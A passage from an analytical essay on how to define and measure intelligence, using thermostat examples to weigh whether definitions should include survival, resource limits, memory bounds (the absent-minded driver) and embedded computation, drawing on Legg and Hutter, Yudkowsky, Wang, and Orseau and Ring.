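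Guided missiles are also a problem for definitions that include survival. A missile must stay intact until it reaches its target, but success then destroys it. Scrambling its information about the target would make it miss and might well make it last longer, so that information has a negative viability value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret negative values as the system misrepresenting the world, and they count this as an advantage of their theory because meaningful information should be capable of error. But the missile's information is accurate, and the missile is destroyed because of that accuracy, so their interpretation is wrong in this case.

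Jonas would reply that the missile's purpose belongs to the people who launched it. That reply doesn't work for a honeybee, which is alive and maintains itself. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. One could treat the colony as the agent, since the colony benefits. But then an observer has chosen the agent's boundary to get the right answer, which is what requiring survival was supposed to prevent.

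Another option is to appeal to evolutionary history. According to teleosemantics, a view in philosophy, a signal means whatever it correlated with in the past when natural selection favoured the response to it. The bee's response to an intruder can then have a purpose even though it kills the bee. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach because it makes meaning depend on a system's past and doesn't apply to anything that hasn't evolved. But it is hard to see how they could explain the bee without either appealing to history or moving the boundary.

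One of Ashby's examples doesn't fit a definition based on survival well either. A compound microscope reverses the image, so a student who wants to move an object to the left has to push the slide to the right. Students are clumsy at first but get used to it in a few days. Their later movements are better because they centre the object in the view, but the students' chances of survival are the same as before. Ashby acknowledged that applying his claim about learning to humans would need a long discussion.

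He could still say that people can learn such things only because learning helped their ancestors survive. Ashby's 1956 book describes eyes, claws and shells as products of two billion years of selection, and the brain as one more means to survival. This is a good explanation of why brains exist, but it doesn't follow that survival belongs in the definition of what brains do. Eyes also evolved because they kept animals alive, yet an optician can measure eyesight without finding out how long patients live.

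The argument from preconditions has a similar gap, because survival can be useful for a goal without being part of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are right that an agent must usually exist to achieve anything. But a chess program also needs electricity until the game ends, and nobody includes the power supply in a definition of chess skill. Survival is useful for nearly every goal, which is a reason to expect capable agents to protect themselves.

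These counterexamples don't refute the claim that survival is the source of an agent's own norms. The missile, the optician and the chess program concern how well something performs, while Jonas and Barandiaran et al. ask whether the result matters to the thing itself. A body that can die may be the right requirement for the result to matter, although the honeybee shows that an organism's ends can go beyond its own survival.

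Suppose a manufacturer gives the fragile thermostat a tougher casing that no temperature can break. The thermostat follows the same rule as before and keeps the same room between 2 and 3. If survival were part of the definition of intelligence, the new casing would have made the thermostat less intelligent. It is more natural to say that the thermostat controls the temperature as well as before, but its survival no longer depends on doing so.

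## Must a definition limit time, memory or energy?

Suppose the manufacturer now replaces the thermostat's metal strip with a supercomputer. The supercomputer simulates a million possible futures of the room before each decision but still always turns on the heat when the reading is cold, so the thermostat's policy hasn't changed. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time and memory out of universal intelligence. Two agents that act identically therefore get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation.

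This result is right if intelligence is what an agent achieves, but if it is what an agent achieves relative to the resources it uses, the metal strip should easily score higher. The usual argument for counting resources uses the example of brute force, or trying every possibility in turn. Yampolskiy (2011) points out that brute force solves the hardest computational problems exactly, but is far too slow for large ones. Under a definition that ignores time, that slowness doesn't lower an agent's score.

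### Dividing by resources

In his October 2008 essay "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization", Yudkowsky proposed dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it uses. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one could also divide by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the agent.

The trouble starts when the resources are close to zero. After one step from a random temperature, "heat when cold" had an average optimisation power of 1.06 bits, and each stuck heater had 0.53. Here are the same scores divided by three different resources:

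| Policy | Bits per internal state | Bits per bit of memory | Bits per unit of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 0.53 | 1.06 | 2.64 |
| Always on | 0.53 | Infinite | 0.53 |
| Always off | 0.53 | Infinite | Infinite |

A heater that is stuck off is infinitely efficient because it stores no information and uses no energy. It matches or beats a thermostat on every measure of resource use, but it never keeps the room more comfortable than the thermostat does.

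The economist Robin Hanson objected to using a single ratio. He suggested a production function, which gives a system's output for every combination of inputs and so shows how much a little more of each input would add. Even for a thermostat, the value of extra memory depends on the sensor. With the original sensor, the four-state machine can hold the room between 3 and 4, which no reactive policy can do. If the sensor's switching point is one degree higher, the ordinary thermostat can do the same job, so the extra memory adds nothing.

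Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* that Hanson's method also divides output by resources, but in smaller increments. Economists can use market prices to compare different inputs, but an observer of an unfamiliar mind can't. If the mind treats a unit of memory as worth two units of processing power, memory may be that useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

He also conceded that his own division was "handwaving", and gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but a blind search would need about a trillion tries to get a 40-bit result. If each try takes one operation, the 40-bit mind may only be guessing. An 80-bit result would take about 10²⁴ tries, so the other mind is some 600 billion times faster than guessing. A thermostat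 that gets 2 bits from a single operation has a ratio 50 billion times that of either mind.

Yudkowsky still wanted a definition to account for resources somehow, because otherwise natural selection might look as intelligent as human engineers. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and perhaps 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he thought engineers given the same time and number of experiments would do far better. He was willing to accept a partial ordering, which ranks one agent above another when the first does better with the same resources.

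A commenter on the essay defined a resource as something that can serve several goals, but that an agent can't use for one goal and still have for another. Under this definition, efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. A thermostat whose only goal is comfort has no reason to save fuel, although the people who pay for the fuel have other goals to save it for.

### Does a thermostat adapt?

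*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes scarcity part of the definition instead of the score. The system must have limited speed and memory and work in real time, with tasks that can arrive at any moment and lose value if delayed. It must also accept tasks with any content. Its knowledge is insufficient if it has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources are insufficient if it lacks the time or memory to run such a procedure.

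The one-bit thermostat is finite and works in real time, but it already has everything its only task requires. It also does not adapt, because a cold reading changes its output while its rule stays the same. The thermostat closely fits Wang's description of the opposite of intelligence, "having a constant and invariant ability", which he identifies with instinct in animals and computation in computers.

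Win-stay, lose-shift is harder to classify. Wang requires adaptation to happen within one system's lifetime and to depend on its experience, which excludes evolution. This learner's choices do depend on its experience, but its way of learning never changes, and it isn't open to new kinds of task. The lack of openness is the better reason to exclude it, because many programs that are more capable also have a fixed way of learning.

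Wang treats adaptation as an attempt that doesn't have to succeed. The adjustments made by a win-stay, lose-shift agent therefore count as adaptive even when the rewarded option alternates and the agent keeps losing. In a reply called *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving task success a slightly larger role, as people do when they call animals or human experts intelligent.

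Wang accepts that a fixed rule is often simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In the ordinary room, a thermostat that had to learn its rule would be more intelligent by his definition, but it would not control the temperature any better and would waste some steps learning.

### The absent-minded driver

Limits can also change which behaviour is best. Under Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, the best program is the one that does best when running on a particular machine. If the machine has too little memory, the best program may have to act at random.

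In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver planning a late-night trip home from a bar. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. Beyond it there is only a motel, with a payoff of 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one.

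A fixed plan must do the same thing at both exits, so always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit,

expected payoff = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. The best choice, p = 2/3, earns 4/3. The driver then ends up in the disastrous area 3/9 of the time, at home 2/9 and at the motel 4/9.

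The driver has to randomise separately at each exit, because tossing one coin in the bar and sticking to the result would only average the payoffs of the two fixed plans. Piccione and Rubinstein also show that randomising at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice on one journey without being able to tell.

A thermostat has the same problem when the comfort band is 3 to 4, because its sensor reads warm at both temperatures. The best deterministic reactive policy spends half its time in the band. A randomized policy that heats when the reading is cold, and heats with probability 1/3 when it is warm, spends 62% of its time in the band.

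### Beliefs without memory

Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so 60% of the exits that the driver encounters are first exits. A driver who uses this 60% to recalculate the best plan at an exit will decide to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would earn only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox, because the best plan seems to change even though the driver has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things.

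The recalculation assumes that a change of mind at one exit also changes what the driver does at the other. If the other choice stays as planned, exiting now and continuing now both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reach a similar result by treating the driver at each exit as a separate self. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning in advance and deciding at the exit involve different considerations but are consistent with each other.

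A difficulty remains for an observer attributing beliefs. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver problem with endless identical exits, in which only taking the second counts as success. A driver with no memory who takes each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1/2. The unique best policy for such a driver is therefore to toss a fair coin at every exit, whereas without a limit on memory, only a deterministic policy can be the unique best one.

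Suppose the observer says that the driver wants the second exit and believes that the first is coming up. After the driver passes one exit, the updated belief is that the second is next. Anyone who believed that would turn off, but this driver tosses the coin again. McGregor and colleagues conclude that no beliefs an observer could attribute to this driver would update by their version of Bayes' rule. An observer can still call the policy the best one available without memory, but can't explain each toss by beliefs that update as the driver passes exits.

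Ignoring the memory limit can also make a well-designed agent look aimless. This driver chooses by flipping a fair coin, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives it a score of 0, because no goal predicts its choices better than chance.

### When the room computes the thermostat

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) lets the environment set nearly all of the agent's limits, rather than adding them to the definition one at a time. It starts from the problem that AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, would compute forever and never act. Combining universal intelligence with bounded optimality fixes this by limiting the computing steps and memory the agent can use in each interaction. If the agent exceeds these limits, a default action replaces its choice.

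That agent still sits outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Orseau and Ring therefore move its program and memory into the environment, which can read or overwrite them. At this stage a separate machine of unlimited power still runs the program. In the final version, the environment runs it too:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

- π₁ is the agent's initial program, and πₜ is what that part of the environment contains at step t.
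- ρ gives the probability of each possible next content.
- u is a score from 0 to 1 for the history so far.
- γₜ is the weight of step t.

The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value. The formula has no separate actions or observations, and no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing gets done. The initial program still needs a maximum length, or the best one might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret this maximum as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write.

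Suppose a thermostat runs on a battery with 100 units of charge, and the heater stays off once the battery is flat. A simple device uses one unit per decision, while a device that simulates the future uses ten. If both follow the rule "heat when cold" and start in the comfort band, the simple device makes 100 correct decisions and the other makes ten. A comfort score therefore penalises wasted energy even if it has no term for efficiency.

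A definition can include survival in the same way. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent made of cells in a grid like that of John Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn each cell on or off. The agent scores 1 for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", stays intact, and moving patterns from outside can destroy it. They could instead have scored the number of cells that are on across the grid. The agent would then need to protect itself only as far as this helped keep cells on.

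However, an embedded agent's environment can read its program, so it can reward two programs differently even if they behave identically. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it 0 and gives every other agent 1. The boundary between agent and environment may also become unclear as soon as they start to interact. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. This doubt seems fair for comparing thermostats, since nearly all the work is in specifying ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know little about the ρ of our own universe.

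*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also has the environment simulate the agent, and uses that environment as the reference machine for description length. This gives a reason to choose one reference machine over another, but the lengths then depend on the environment.

### Thinking while the room cools

A definition can penalize slow thinking without embedding the whole agent in the environment. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment each pause while the other computes. As Zimmermann and colleagues point out, such an agent can't know whether its latest input took a second or a billion years to arrive. In their own framework, the environment keeps running while the agent computes.

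Suppose a thermostat follows "heat when cold" but needs several steps to turn a reading into a decision. Its last output stands in the meantime, and it takes its next reading when it has finished. In the original room with a comfort band of 2 to 3, it settles into the same cycle from every starting temperature:

| Steps needed to decide | Share of time in the band |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 67% |
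| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 25% |

Switching the heater at random at every step keeps the room in the band 40% of the time, so a thermostat that takes three steps to apply the right rule does worse than random switching. If the room's temperature did not change while the thermostat was deciding, every row would be 100%.

Because both machines run at the same time, Zimmermann and colleagues can also distinguish adaptation, which finds a better action for the same situation, from self-improvement, which finds the same action faster. A thermostat that took one step instead of three to choose an action would double its time in the band without changing its rule. A model that paused the room while the thermostat computed would not show this improvement.

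### Which limits to state

A score needs a stated limit if changing that limit could reverse the ranking of the agents. Decision time relative to the speed of the environment is one such limit, as the coin-tossing heater shows. Memory is another, as is whether the agent may randomise, because the best driver with no memory would do poorly compared with drivers that have one bit. The length of the run must also be stated when scores add up over time.

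A definition needs to limit energy only if the energy can run out or someone has another use for it. It needs to limit the amount of computation only if computing causes delay or drains a battery. A maximum program length is necessary for defining the best possible agent, but not for comparing two existing thermostats.

Agents can be compared without a ratio by reporting what each one achieved and what resources it used. One agent then ranks above another only if it achieved at least as much, used no more of any resource, and did better on at least one of these measures. If fuel is the only resource that counts, "heat when cold" beats "always on" after one step, because it is more likely to have the room in the band and burns less fuel. It doesn't beat "always off", which does worse but burns nothing. Choosing between them requires a price for fuel and a value for comfort, and households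 could reasonably disagree about both.
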